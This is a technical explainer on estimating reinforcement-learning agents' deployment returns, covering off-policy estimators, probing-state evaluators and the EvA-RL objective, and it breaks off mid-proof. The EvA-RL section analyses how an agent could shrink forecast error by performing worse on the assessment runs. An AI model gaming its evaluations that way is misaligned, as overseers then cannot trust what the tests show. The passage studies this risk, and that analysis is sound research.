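# Training reinforcement-learning agents whose short evaluation runs predict deployment performance

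## Why an agent's long-run return is hard to estimate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, its surroundings change, and a numerical reward scores the result. Training usually takes place in a simulator or under close supervision, and people tend to ask how well the agent will do in real use only after training. Finding out can be slow and dangerous. A driving agent may need thousands of hours on the road before its accident record is informative, and some accidents would happen during those hours.

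Estimating an agent's long-run return is an old problem, and the older methods all work on an agent that has already finished training. One line of research instead addresses the problem during training, aiming for an agent whose behaviour in a few brief, safe runs predicts how it will do over long ones. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) proposed the central method in this research, EvA-RL, which trains an agent for both high reward and small prediction error.

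### A driving agent as a decision process

The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning agent is the Markov decision process. For a driving agent, the state $s$ at each moment consists of the car's position and speed, the road, and the other traffic. The agent picks an action $a$, such as a steering angle and pedal pressure. The world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives a reward $r$, perhaps a small positive number for progress and minus 200 for a collision. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car reached the current state.

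The agent's policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. Let the policy drive for $H$ steps and the result is a run $h$, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

$$g(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from start state $s$; an empty road has a higher value than the wrong side of a busy one. The average of $V^\pi(s)$ over the start states that occur in practice is the policy's expected return, $J(\pi)$, and this is the number that anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent would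 like to have.

Training pushes $J$ upwards. A common family of algorithms, policy-gradient methods, adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, g(h) \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

The formula makes actions more probable after a good run and less probable after a bad one. The algorithm replaces the expectation with an average over a modest number of runs. That average is noisy, but much of the noise cancels over the many small steps of training. Evaluation can't rely on this cancellation, because it has to produce one trustworthy number for one fixed policy. The returns from training help only a little, since most of them belong to earlier versions of the network. The formula also doesn't take into account how hard $J$ will be to estimate later.

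### Running the finished agent

The obvious approach is to let the agent drive and take the average. With $N$ complete runs, the Monte Carlo estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{MC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(h_i).$$

Averaging the returns from full-length runs gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average, without a model of traffic or any assumption about the policy. However, it requires running the policy being evaluated in the environment where people will use it.

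Estimating an agent's average return precisely can take many full runs. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of a single return divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of runs. If returns have a standard deviation of 20, a standard error of 1 takes $20^2 = 400$ runs, and a standard error of one half takes 1,600. A standard deviation of 20 is not unusual. An agent that collides on one run in a hundred, losing 200 points each time, has about that much spread from collisions alone. Its 400 test runs would include about four collisions, and the standard error of one point would correspond to half a percentage point of collision rate, when the true rate is one per cent. Engineers need a new set of runs each time they retrain the policy.

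Developers of real vehicles avoid this problem by using test courses, simulators and short drives with a professional ready to take over. But Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a fixed subset of situations or an inaccurate simulator generally gives a biased estimate, and that more runs do not remove the bias.

### Reweighting another driver's runs

Often there are plenty of logs from some other driver: a human, or last year's version of the software. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy $\pi$ from runs that a different behaviour policy $\pi_b$ produced. The classical tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged runs that the target policy would have been likelier to produce:

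$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(h_i) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

The product is the probability of the run under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the estimate doesn't require a model of the traffic. The estimate is unbiased if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the target policy might take, which is called the coverage condition. For example, a log in which no one overtakes contains no information about how an agent that overtakes would perform.

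The method also requires the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each logged action. A software driver can record these probabilities, but analysts have to estimate them for a human driver. Some applications in *PERRY* (2025), a paper on confidence intervals for off-policy estimates, also use estimated probabilities.

The main weakness of importance sampling is that its weight is a product of one factor per step. Suppose the behaviour policy picks between two actions equally often, and the target policy picks them 75% and 25% of the time, in every state. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.5 or 0.5. The factor averages exactly 1, as it should, but its second moment (the average of its square) is $\tfrac12(1.5^2) + \tfrac12(0.5^2) = 1.25$. Second moments multiply over independent steps, so after 100 steps the weight's second moment is $1.25^{100}$, or about 5 billion.

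A typical logged run contains each action 50 times and gets a weight of $0.75^{50}$, less than one millionth. Only about one run in 3.5 million resembles the target's driving, with at least 75 uses of the preferred action. Although the estimate is unbiased, an analyst with ten thousand logged runs will almost certainly see a weighted average near zero, whatever the true return is. On the rare occasion when a matching run appears, the estimate jumps to an absurd value.

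The numbers in this example are not unusual. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares seven estimators on a simulated home-visiting programme, at horizons from 4 to 64. The action probabilities in that simulation give a corresponding growth factor of about 1.06 to 1.64 per step, depending on the state.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, bound the error in estimating a target policy's return from $n$ runs of an old policy. If the target policy is never more than $C$ times as likely as the old one to take an action, the bound for runs of $H$ steps grows with $\sqrt{C^H / n}$. It stays moderate only if $C$ is within roughly $1/H$ of 1. For 100 steps, this means the target policy can make no action more than about 1% likelier than the old policy does. The bound's exponential growth with $H$ is usually called the curse of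 horizon.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found a partial remedy. A reward at step $t$ cannot depend on actions the driver takes afterwards, so there is no reason to multiply it by their ratios. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point. Write $\rho_t$ for the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the action at step $t$. One run then contributes

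$$\rho_0 r_0 + \gamma\, \rho_0 \rho_1\, r_1 + \gamma^2 \rho_0 \rho_1 \rho_2\, r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1} \rho_0 \rho_1 \cdots \rho_{H-1}\, r_{H-1},$$

and the estimate is the average of this sum over all $N$ runs. The method needs the same data and is still unbiased. In the 75/25 example the tenth reward now carries a weight with a second moment of about 9, which is manageable. The hundredth still carries 5 billion. Discounting shrinks the late terms, but to outrun a growth of 1.25 per step the discount factor would have to fall below about 0.89, and such an agent would barely look twenty steps ahead.

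Precup and colleagues also studied weighted variants, which divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. An enormous weight then appears in the denominator too, so it can no longer make the estimate enormous. But dividing this way introduces bias. When one run dominates the sum, the estimate is close to that run's return.

### Learning values from single steps

Importance sampling can need billions of runs even when much less data is enough to evaluate a policy. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the policy that generated the log chooses at random. A moderate log is enough to learn each action's reward, and those rewards are enough to calculate the return of any policy. The variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially with the length of the run, because the method treats every sequence of actions as a separate case and does not use the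 fact that they all pass through the same state.

In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) derived a lower bound on the variance of every unbiased estimator for the case where the state is the entire history, and the bound contains the squared cumulative weights. In *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022) show that, in general, the error unavoidably grows exponentially with the horizon without the Markov property. If the property holds and the two policies visit similar states, the best achievable error can be limited to polynomial growth. The Markov assumption therefore makes long horizons tractable, but a driving agent satisfies it only approximately when its sensors miss something important, such as a car hidden behind a lorry.

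Fitted Q-evaluation uses the Markov property directly. It estimates the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. This function obeys a consistency rule, the Bellman equation: the value now equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands next. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary guess $\hat Q_0$ and repeatedly solves a regression,

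$$\hat Q_{k} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in D} \Big( f(s,a) - r - \gamma\, \hat Q_{k-1}(s', \pi) \Big)^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions the network can represent and $\hat Q_{k-1}(s', \pi)$ averages over the actions $\pi$ would take in $s'$. The estimate of $J$ is the final $\hat Q$, averaged over start states and the target's first actions.

Fitted Q-evaluation requires much less of the data. It can use single transitions in any order, without the behaviour policy's probabilities. The data need to cover the states and actions the target policy visits, rather than whole runs. For a closely related method, Jiang and Xie prove an error bound that replaces $C^H$ with the largest ratio between how often the target policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. In the one-state version of the 75/25 example, this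 ratio is 1.5 for any run length.

The iteration can instead produce biased estimates, or even diverge. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result showing that divergence is possible even with infinite data, exact minimisation and a one-parameter linear function class that contains the true $Q^\pi$. The cause is that the regression target changes in every round. The network must therefore be able to represent every intermediate target as well as the right final answer, a condition known as Bellman completeness. A bigger network does not necessarily help, since enlarging the function class adds new candidates whose own targets may fall outside it. The network also extrapolates where the logs contain little data. If no logged driver ever took a certain bend at speed, $\hat Q$ will still produce a value for doing so.

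### Correcting a learned value with real rewards

Doubly robust estimators put the two approaches together. They begin with learned values $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ and then use weighted real rewards to correct them. The correction rests on the surprise at each step, the gap between what the learned function predicted and what followed:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t, a_t).$$

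With $w_t = \rho_0 \rho_1 \cdots \rho_t$, the product of action ratios up to step $t$, one run contributes

$$\hat V(s_0) + w_0 \delta_0 + \gamma\, w_1 \delta_1 + \cdots + \gamma^{H-1} w_{H-1} \delta_{H-1},$$

and the estimate is again the average over all runs. If $\hat Q$ is right, the surprises average out to zero and errors in the weights do no systematic harm. If the weights are right, the corrections cancel the errors in $\hat Q$ on average. Hence "doubly robust": one of the two may be wrong. Setting $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ to zero gives back per-decision importance sampling.

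The doubly robust estimator needs the same inputs as the methods it combines: whole runs, action probabilities and a fitted value function, preferably fitted on separate data so that the estimate stays unbiased. Jiang and Li tested it on Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock itself out of a valley, using 100-step runs from a policy that picked among three actions at random. They mixed the target policy with this random policy in four proportions. With the best split of the data, the doubly robust estimate was more accurate than ordinary and weighted importance sampling in all four cases. On a sailing task with random transitions, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimate in two of the four cases.

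Mountain Car is an easy test because its dynamics are deterministic. In Jiang and Li's variance formula, a good $\hat Q$ removes the noise from the driver's choice of actions, but the noise from the world's randomness remains, multiplied by the squared weights. This noise is large on a road full of other drivers. Uehara and colleagues accordingly find that the error of this form of the estimator still grows exponentially with the horizon. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator and added a way to blend model-based and importance-sampling estimates, often with errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. If both the weights and the learned values are poor, however, the blended estimate will be unreliable too.

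### Off-policy evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work avoids long products by estimating a single occupancy ratio for each state and action, which is how often the pair would occur under the target policy relative to how often it appears in the logs. Averaging the logged rewards, each multiplied by its ratio, gives the target policy's value up to a constant factor. The difficulty is then in learning the ratio. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) learns it in rounds, each time fitting the candidate ratio closest to that round's target in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. With this measure, the procedure converges under a weaker condition than fitted Q-evaluation usually needs, essentially that the function class can represent the true ratio.

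Logs still can't fully determine a target policy's value if they lack some of its behaviour. One method counts reward only up to the first state-action pair the logs don't cover, which gives a lower bound on the value if all rewards are non-negative. A driving reward with collision penalties would first need a constant added to make every reward non-negative, and the bound would then amount to assuming the worst about everything after the first uncovered pair.

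An analyst also has to choose among these estimators, each with its own network sizes and settings. In ordinary machine learning, the analyst would hold back some labelled examples and see which model does best on them. Here the missing label is the target policy's return, which no one has measured. Checking how well each candidate $\hat Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation on held-out transitions can favour the wrong candidate, because with random transitions the squared discrepancy includes a noise term that differs between candidates. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) still describes the choice as a central challenge. Its proposed method scores each candidate against its differences from all the others. The method was often more accurate than an earlier tournament method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged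 robot, and about as accurate on the DeepOPE benchmark.

*Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) compares four trained policies on a retrieval task in the advance approval of medical care. Weighted importance sampling, with the weights clipped, ranked a policy trained by direct preference optimisation first, with an estimated return of −0.012 against −0.021 for one trained by implicit Q-learning. Fitted Q-evaluation reversed their order, with estimates of −0.34 for the first policy and −0.17 for the second. When the researchers ran the second policy, its return was positive, so fitted Q-evaluation had given the higher estimate to a policy that did well but got the sign of its return wrong. Without the live runs, the researchers would have had little basis for choosing between the two rankings.

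### The driving test

All of these methods take the policy as given. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that this is part of the problem, because the field trains an arbitrary policy first and only then looks for a way to measure it. They use the driving test as a comparison. An examiner watches a learner briefly on a few chosen streets, and from that can predict a fair amount about years of driving on other streets. They attribute this to how smoothly people generalise. Someone who slows down for a pedestrian at one crossing will very probably do so at the next.

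They cite no evidence for that claim about people, and smoothness is perhaps not the only explanation, since examiners also have long experience of how other learners turned out. The claim about machines is better supported. A neural network trained only to maximise return can brake correctly at every crossing on the test route and behave quite differently at one with unfamiliar paint, because no term in its training objective connects the two. Two such policies may earn identical test scores but have very different values in deployment, and nothing in ordinary training favours the one whose score is informative.

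## Predicting return from a policy's behaviour in a few states

Off-policy evaluation starts a fresh calculation for each new policy, without using the results for earlier policies. Another approach uses many policies of known return to fit one function, an evaluator, that predicts a policy's return from a description of the policy. A new policy can then be evaluated from its description, without long runs.

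In a fixed environment such a function exists. Let $P_\theta$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy with weights $\theta$, $r_\theta$ the list of expected rewards in each state, and $d_0$ the probabilities of the start states. With finitely many states and no time limit, the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = d_0^\top (I - \gamma P_\theta)^{-1} r_\theta .$$

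Nobody knows $P_\theta$ for a real road, so we can't use the formula to calculate the return in practice. But it means that in a fixed environment, the return depends only on the policy's weights, and a neural network can learn this dependence from examples. Harb, Schaul and colleagues trained networks to do this in *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020).

### Policy Evaluation Networks

The training data come from initialising a policy network at random many times and running each resulting policy for many episodes. Each example pairs one policy with a histogram of its returns. Harb and colleagues divide the range between the lowest and highest observed return, $G_{\min}$ and $G_{\max}$, into $m$ buckets of equal width $h$, and the evaluator outputs a probability $p_i$ for each bucket. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the histogram and these probabilities. The forecast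 is the average of the bucket midpoints,

$$\hat J = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} p_i \left( G_{\min} + \tfrac{h}{2} + i h \right).$$

The network predicts return in buckets rather than as a single number because this tends to regularise the network. Using buckets also prevents any forecast from exceeding the best run in the training data.

Describing a policy is the harder problem. A list of all its weights can be very long and doesn't show how the layers fit together. Harb and colleagues instead feed the policy a small set of inputs, called probing states, and join its outputs into one vector, the policy's fingerprint. The probing states start as random noise. Gradient descent can adjust them together with the evaluator's weights, because the whole calculation from probing state to forecast is differentiable.

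For linear policies, fingerprints and weights are equivalent. Take a policy with a one-dimensional action, $\pi_\theta(s) = \theta^\top s$, and let the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ be $n$ probing states. The fingerprint is $\theta^\top \Phi$. An evaluator that takes the weights as input multiplies them by a matrix $W$ in its first layer, which gives $\theta^\top W$. These are equal when $\Phi = W$, so probing in $n$ states is equivalent to a first layer of $n$ units. If the state has four variables, four linearly independent probing states determine all four weights, and therefore the action in every state. This guarantee does not hold for networks with hidden layers, because two of them can give the same actions in every probing state and different actions elsewhere.

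Harb and colleagues compared the two descriptions on Cart Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They ran 1,000 random policies for 100 episodes each and discarded every policy with an expected return above 30, out of a possible 100. They then held the evaluator fixed and changed the weights of five new policies step by step to raise its forecast. Linear policies reached a return of about 70 with either description. For policies with a hidden layer, the list of weights did not work at all, while fingerprints from 20 probing states brought all five policies close to the optimum.

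On Swimmer, a simulated worm that moves by bending its joints, the best policy from this procedure had a return of about 250, well above published scores for three standard algorithms. Harb and colleagues attribute those algorithms' weakness on this task to discounting, which makes them too short-sighted, whereas the evaluator can forecast undiscounted returns. The evaluator was trained on 500 runs from each of 2,000 policies, so the method required a million full runs before it could predict a new policy's return without a full run.

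### Alternating between critic and actor

Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Parameter-Based Value Functions*, gave the evaluator the policy's weights as input and trained the evaluator and the policy at the same time. They defined three versions: $V(\theta)$ for the return from the usual start states, $V(s,\theta)$ for the return from a given state, and $Q(s,a,\theta)$ for the return after a given action in that state. All three failed on Reacher, a task that DDPG, an ordinary algorithm, solved quickly. The weights are also an unwieldy input, since a policy with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 70,000 of them. *What About Inputing Policy in Value Function* (2020) defines a similar $V(s,\pi)$ that takes a learned representation of the policy as input.

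Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, replaced the weights with a fingerprint. Their evaluator $V_\phi$ has weights $\phi$ and reads the actions in $K$ probing states $\tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_K$. Training solves

$$\min_{\phi,\, \tilde s_1, \dots, \tilde s_K} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\theta, r) \in B} \Big[ \big( V_\phi(\pi_\theta(\tilde s_1), \dots, \pi_\theta(\tilde s_K)) - r \big)^2 \Big],$$

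where $B$ is a batch of earlier policies and $r$ is the return each one earned in a single run.

In each cycle, the algorithm adds random noise to the current policy's weights, runs the altered policy for one episode, and stores its weights and return. It then updates the critic (the evaluator) by adjusting $\phi$ and the probing states together to reduce the squared error of its return predictions for stored policies. Finally, it holds the critic fixed and updates the actor (the policy being trained) along the gradient $\nabla_\theta V_\phi$. This gradient flows to the policy's weights only through the policy's actions in the probing states.

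Faccio and colleagues compare the critic to a teacher who learns which questions to ask and how to mark the answers, and the actor to a student who changes the answers to get a better mark. Training rewards the actor only for raising the critic's forecast, not for keeping it accurate.

### Results on digits and simulated robots

The first test treats classifying handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as a reinforcement-learning task. The policy is a small image classifier, and its reward is the negative of its classification loss on a batch of images. The classifier improves only by following the critic's forecasts, without access to the gradient of the loss. It reached 82.5% test accuracy with 10 probing states and 87% with 50. Ordinary supervised training reaches about 99%, so the critic's forecasts missed much of the available information. The probing states changed from noise into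 recognisable digits, which are the inputs where a classifier's answer is most informative.

The main tests used simulated robots and 200 probing states. The table compares the method's final returns, with standard deviations, to those of augmented random search (ARS) and DDPG. ARS tries random changes to the policy's weights, while DDPG uses a critic that evaluates only the current policy.

| Task | Probing states | ARS | DDPG |
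|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 349 ± 60 | 342 ± 21 | 129 ± 25 |
| Hopper | 2,969 ± 165 | 2,340 ± 199 | 1,634 ± 1,036 |
| Walker | 2,333 ± 343 | 1,488 ± 961 | 2,432 ± 1,330 |
| Ant | 1,549 ± 240 | 1,697 ± 225 | 466 ± 716 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,067 ± 820 | 2,497 ± 611 | 10,695 ± 1,358 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 7,649 ± 2,640 | 4,515 ± 2,733 | 7,377 ± 3,770 |

The clear failure is on HalfCheetah, where DDPG's return was more than three times as high. Faccio and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because DDPG can learn from a good stretch within a poor run, while their critic receives one number for the whole run.

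These figures are the returns of trained policies, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the critic's forecasts are. A critic that overestimated every policy's return by 500 points would still give the actor the correct gradient. Faccio and colleagues tested the forecasts more directly on MNIST. They trained a critic only on classifiers with at most 12% accuracy, froze it, and then trained a new classifier by following the critic's gradient. The new classifier reached about 65% accuracy. The forecasts were fairly accurate for the first 80 or so gradient steps and then got worse, presumably because the classifier had moved too far from the critic's training data. Forecasts could get worse in the same way for any policy trained against a fixed evaluator.

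Fingerprints carry over to policies of a different design. A critic trained on Swimmer policies with hidden layers guided a new linear policy to a return of 345, against 360 for the best policy in its training data. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (Faccio, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) explains why. Reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the list of weights but not the behaviour, and a layer of 256 units has more than $10^{500}$ orderings. An evaluator that takes weights as input has to learn that all these orderings give the same policy, whereas their fingerprints are identical.

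### Copying a policy from three states

Some tasks need very few probing states. The method in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* used five to reach returns of 314 on Swimmer and 2,790 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. On Walker, a two-legged robot, it needed at least 50 to pass 2,000.

Faccio and colleagues then tried to copy a whole policy from its actions in a few probing states. For Swimmer, they picked three of the five probing states by hand, recorded a near-optimal policy's actions there, and trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce only those three actions. The copy had a return of 355, against 364 for the original. On Hopper, a copy trained on five states had a return of 2,200, against 2,450 for the original. Two of those five states were physically impossible positions for the robot. The Swimmer copy never came near one of its three states, but that state still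 mattered because it determined what the copy did when it was far from the other two.

Three actions do not determine how a Swimmer policy behaves, because many networks that produce those same actions would swim badly. The copy did well because a freshly initialised network trained on three points tends to vary smoothly between them, and smooth variation happens to be good enough for swimming. A policy with a different training history might match all three actions but behave differently between those points, like the driving agent at the crossing with unfamiliar paint. Faccio and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks themselves seem to require learning only a few crucial actions.

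### What a short run adds to a single action

Once the evaluator exists, computing a policy's fingerprint takes only one pass through the policy network per probing state, with no simulator or rewards. The fingerprint therefore contains no information about what the actions lead to, so the evaluator must learn that entirely from the returns of earlier policies.

Suppose a car is $x$ metres off the centre of its lane and its policy makes a correction of $-kx$ at each step, so the next offset is $(1-k)x$. One probe at $x = 1$ reveals $k$, which fully determines the policy. With $k = 1.9$, the offset changes sides and shrinks by a tenth at each step, so a car that starts 1 metre off centre is within 8 centimetres of the centre after 25 steps. With $k = 2.1$, the offset grows by a tenth at each step and reaches almost 11 metres. A 25-step run makes this difference obvious, but the two probed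 actions differ only slightly, and an evaluator can predict from them that one car stays on the road and the other leaves it only if its training data included policies on both sides of $k = 2$.

A run can also reveal a change in the environment. If a new car turns 20% further for the same steering command, the policy with $k = 1.9$ becomes unstable too, because each step now multiplies the offset by $-1.28$. The forecast stays the same because the policy's fingerprint has not changed.

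Fingerprints can also exaggerate differences. Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *π2vec*, give the example of two policies that pick random actions in every state. Their recorded actions differ almost everywhere, but their behaviour is equally aimless. *π2vec* therefore describes a policy by the situations it leads to. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and fitted Q-evaluation estimates their discounted sum over the policy's future,

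$$\psi_\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \phi(s_{t+i}) \right].$$

The policy is described by the average of $\psi_\pi$ over a fixed sample of logged states, and a linear regression predicts return from this description. In tests on three simulated and two real robot setups, Scarpellini and colleagues found that this outperformed a description based on actions. But the method never runs the new policy, so it needs good logs as much as fitted Q-evaluation does.

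The evaluator in EvA-RL instead takes as input the start states and returns of a few short runs. Those returns reflect 10 or 25 steps of real behaviour, but each one summarises a run as a single number and omits the actions. Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that using full trajectories might make forecasts more accurate in complex settings.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The method in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* evaluates every policy on the same learned probing states. Faccio and colleagues consider this a limitation because different policies may need different probing states, and they propose generating the states dynamically or retrieving them from the agent's past experience.

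Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, studied probing recurrent networks with inputs chosen in response to earlier outputs. A recurrent network's output depends on its earlier inputs, so it has to be probed with sequences rather than isolated states. They proved that telling $n$ known functions apart takes $n-1$ probes in the worst case, whether or not the probes adapt. For some sets of functions, though, adaptive probing needs exponentially fewer probes than fixed probing.

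Choosing each question based on earlier answers can take far fewer questions than using a fixed list. Suppose yes-or-no questions form a binary tree ten levels deep, where each answer determines which question is relevant next and every irrelevant question gets a "no". Following the answers down the tree identifies one of 1,024 functions in ten questions. A fixed list would have to include all 512 questions on the last level, because for each of them, two functions differ only in their answer to that question.

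In the experiments, a second network had to imitate each recurrent network from a summary of 16 numbers. For networks trained on simple formal languages, the average loss was 0.015 with adaptive probing, 0.023 with fixed probing, and at least 0.043 with methods that read the weights. The confidence intervals of the two probing methods overlapped slightly. For networks trained on digits, both probing methods had a loss of 0.017. Adaptive probing was sometimes unstable in training. A method that reads the weights but ignores the order of hidden units was the most consistent at predicting a digit network's accuracy, a task closer to forecasting return.

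### Policy-conditioned value functions since 2025

Reading the weights also did better than probing in a larger reinforcement-learning test. In *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions*, Bohlinger and Peters (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot in up to 4,096 parallel environments, each running a differently perturbed policy. With raw weights as input, the method was competitive with two standard algorithms, provided it had at least 2,048 environments and kept every policy weight between −0.1 and 0.1. It did worse with a fingerprint from 200 learned probing states, even when the raw weights were added. Bohlinger and Peters mention no separate tuning for the fingerprint version, which may have disadvantaged it. Still, the result suggests that the success of fingerprints in 2022 depended partly on the training setup.

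Bai, Han and colleagues (2025) returned to probing states in *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic*. Their critic takes the policy's hidden activations in those states as input, along with its actions, so it probably depends more on the policy network's design than a critic that uses only actions. It learns from single steps, as fitted Q-evaluation does, and can use each stored step to train on several current policies at once. On eight tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, the method matched or exceeded carefully tuned versions of two standard algorithms in average return. Bai and colleagues caution that their experiments do not separate the effect of giving the critic the policy from the effects of other design choices. They also cite a 2023 benchmark in which several earlier methods of this kind could not compete with a standard algorithm.

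A language model can be described by its results instead of its actions. In *V₀*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model by a list of earlier prompts, each marked as solved or failed, and use the list to forecast whether the model will solve a new prompt. Their evaluator needs no retraining as the model changes. They tested it on three models during reinforcement learning. In the first pass through the training data, it scored a prompt the model solved above one it failed 88% to 89% of the time, against 64% to 73% for a conventional value model trained alongside the policy. Over the whole of training the gap was smaller, and for one model it almost disappeared.

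Zhang and colleagues also identified a shortcut that could affect any evaluator trained on many policies. Some models are much stronger than others, so an evaluator can reduce its error by estimating a model's overall strength and ignoring the prompt. Such an evaluator would rank models reasonably well but be useless for predicting where a particular model fails. To prevent this, the researchers added a training loss that compares a prompt that a model solved with one that the same model failed. Overall strength cancels out of that comparison, so the evaluator can reduce the loss only by distinguishing between the prompts.

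## Training for return and forecast accuracy together

Unlike the training methods described so far, EvA-RL rewards a policy for being easy to forecast. Its training objective subtracts a penalty for forecasting error from the return. Of two policies with equal returns, training therefore favours the one whose assessment runs give the more accurate forecast.

### The objective

Deshmukh and colleagues look for the policy that solves

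$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}\Big[\, V^\pi(s) - \beta \big( V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s) \big)^2 \Big],$$

where $d_0$ again stands for the probabilities of the start states in deployment.

The first term averages to the expected return $J(\pi)$, so setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. The second term contains $\hat V^\pi(s)$, the evaluator's forecast of $V^\pi(s)$ from the assessment runs.

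Both the value and the forecast depend on the policy, so training can close a gap between them by changing either one. For example, the forecast is too high for a driving agent that does well on the test streets but badly at unfamiliar crossings. The agent can close the gap by learning to brake at the crossings, which raises its true value, or by driving worse on the test streets, which lowers the forecast. Only the first change raises the return, so the objective favours it if the agent can learn it.

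Squaring the gap penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and it penalizes large errors disproportionately. An error of 10 points counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 point. Errors in different states also can't cancel. Suppose two start states are equally likely, and the forecast is 3 points too high in one and 3 points too low in the other. The forecast of the average return is then correct, but the mean squared error, written $e(\pi)$ from here on, is 9.

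Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the average forecast differs from the true expected return by at most $\sqrt{e(\pi)}$, where $e(\pi)$ is the forecast's mean squared error. A policy with a mean squared error of 4 therefore has an expected return within 2 points of its average forecast. Using this bound requires an estimate of $e(\pi)$, which takes some knowledge of the true values.

The evaluability coefficient $\beta$ converts squared forecasting error into a penalty in units of return. With $\beta = 0.01$, a typical error of 10 points carries a penalty equal to one point of return. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies returns by 10 but squared errors by 100, so $\beta$ has to fall to a tenth of its value to keep the same balance. Because of this dependence on reward scale, a good setting for one task may be useless for another. Deshmukh and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.1 in small arcade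 games, but 0.0005 for the main results on simulated robots, where the rewards are on a different scale.

The penalty also limits how far it pays to outperform a forecast. If the forecast for a state stays fixed, the derivative of that state's contribution with respect to its true value is

$$1 - 2\beta \big( V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s) \big).$$

This is positive until the value exceeds the forecast by $1/(2\beta)$, and negative after that. The threshold is 50 points when $\beta = 0.01$ and 5 points when $\beta = 0.1$.

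Suppose the forecast for some state is 5, and the agent can choose between an action worth 8 points and one worth nothing. With $\beta = 0.5$, the objective is highest when the state's value is 6, so the agent should take the better action only 75% of the time. An agent trained for return alone would always take it. The objective penalizes results above and below the forecast equally, so a driver who turns out much safer than the test suggested incurs the same penalty as one who turns out less safe by the same amount.

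### Why a higher coefficient cannot raise the return

Suppose the evaluator's weights are fixed, although its forecasts still vary with the policy's assessment runs. Each policy then has one return $J$ and one forecast error $e$, and the goal of training with coefficient $\beta$ is to find the policy with the highest score $J - \beta e$.

Let policy 1 be the best at some coefficient $\beta_1$, and policy 2 the best at a larger coefficient $\beta_2$. Policy 1 scores at least as high as policy 2 at $\beta_1$:

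$$J_1 - \beta_1 e_1 \;\ge\; J_2 - \beta_1 e_2 .$$

Policy 2 scores at least as high as policy 1 at $\beta_2$:

$$J_2 - \beta_2 e_2 \;\ge\; J_1 - \beta_2 e_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

$$(\beta_2 - \beta_1)(e_1 - e_2) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

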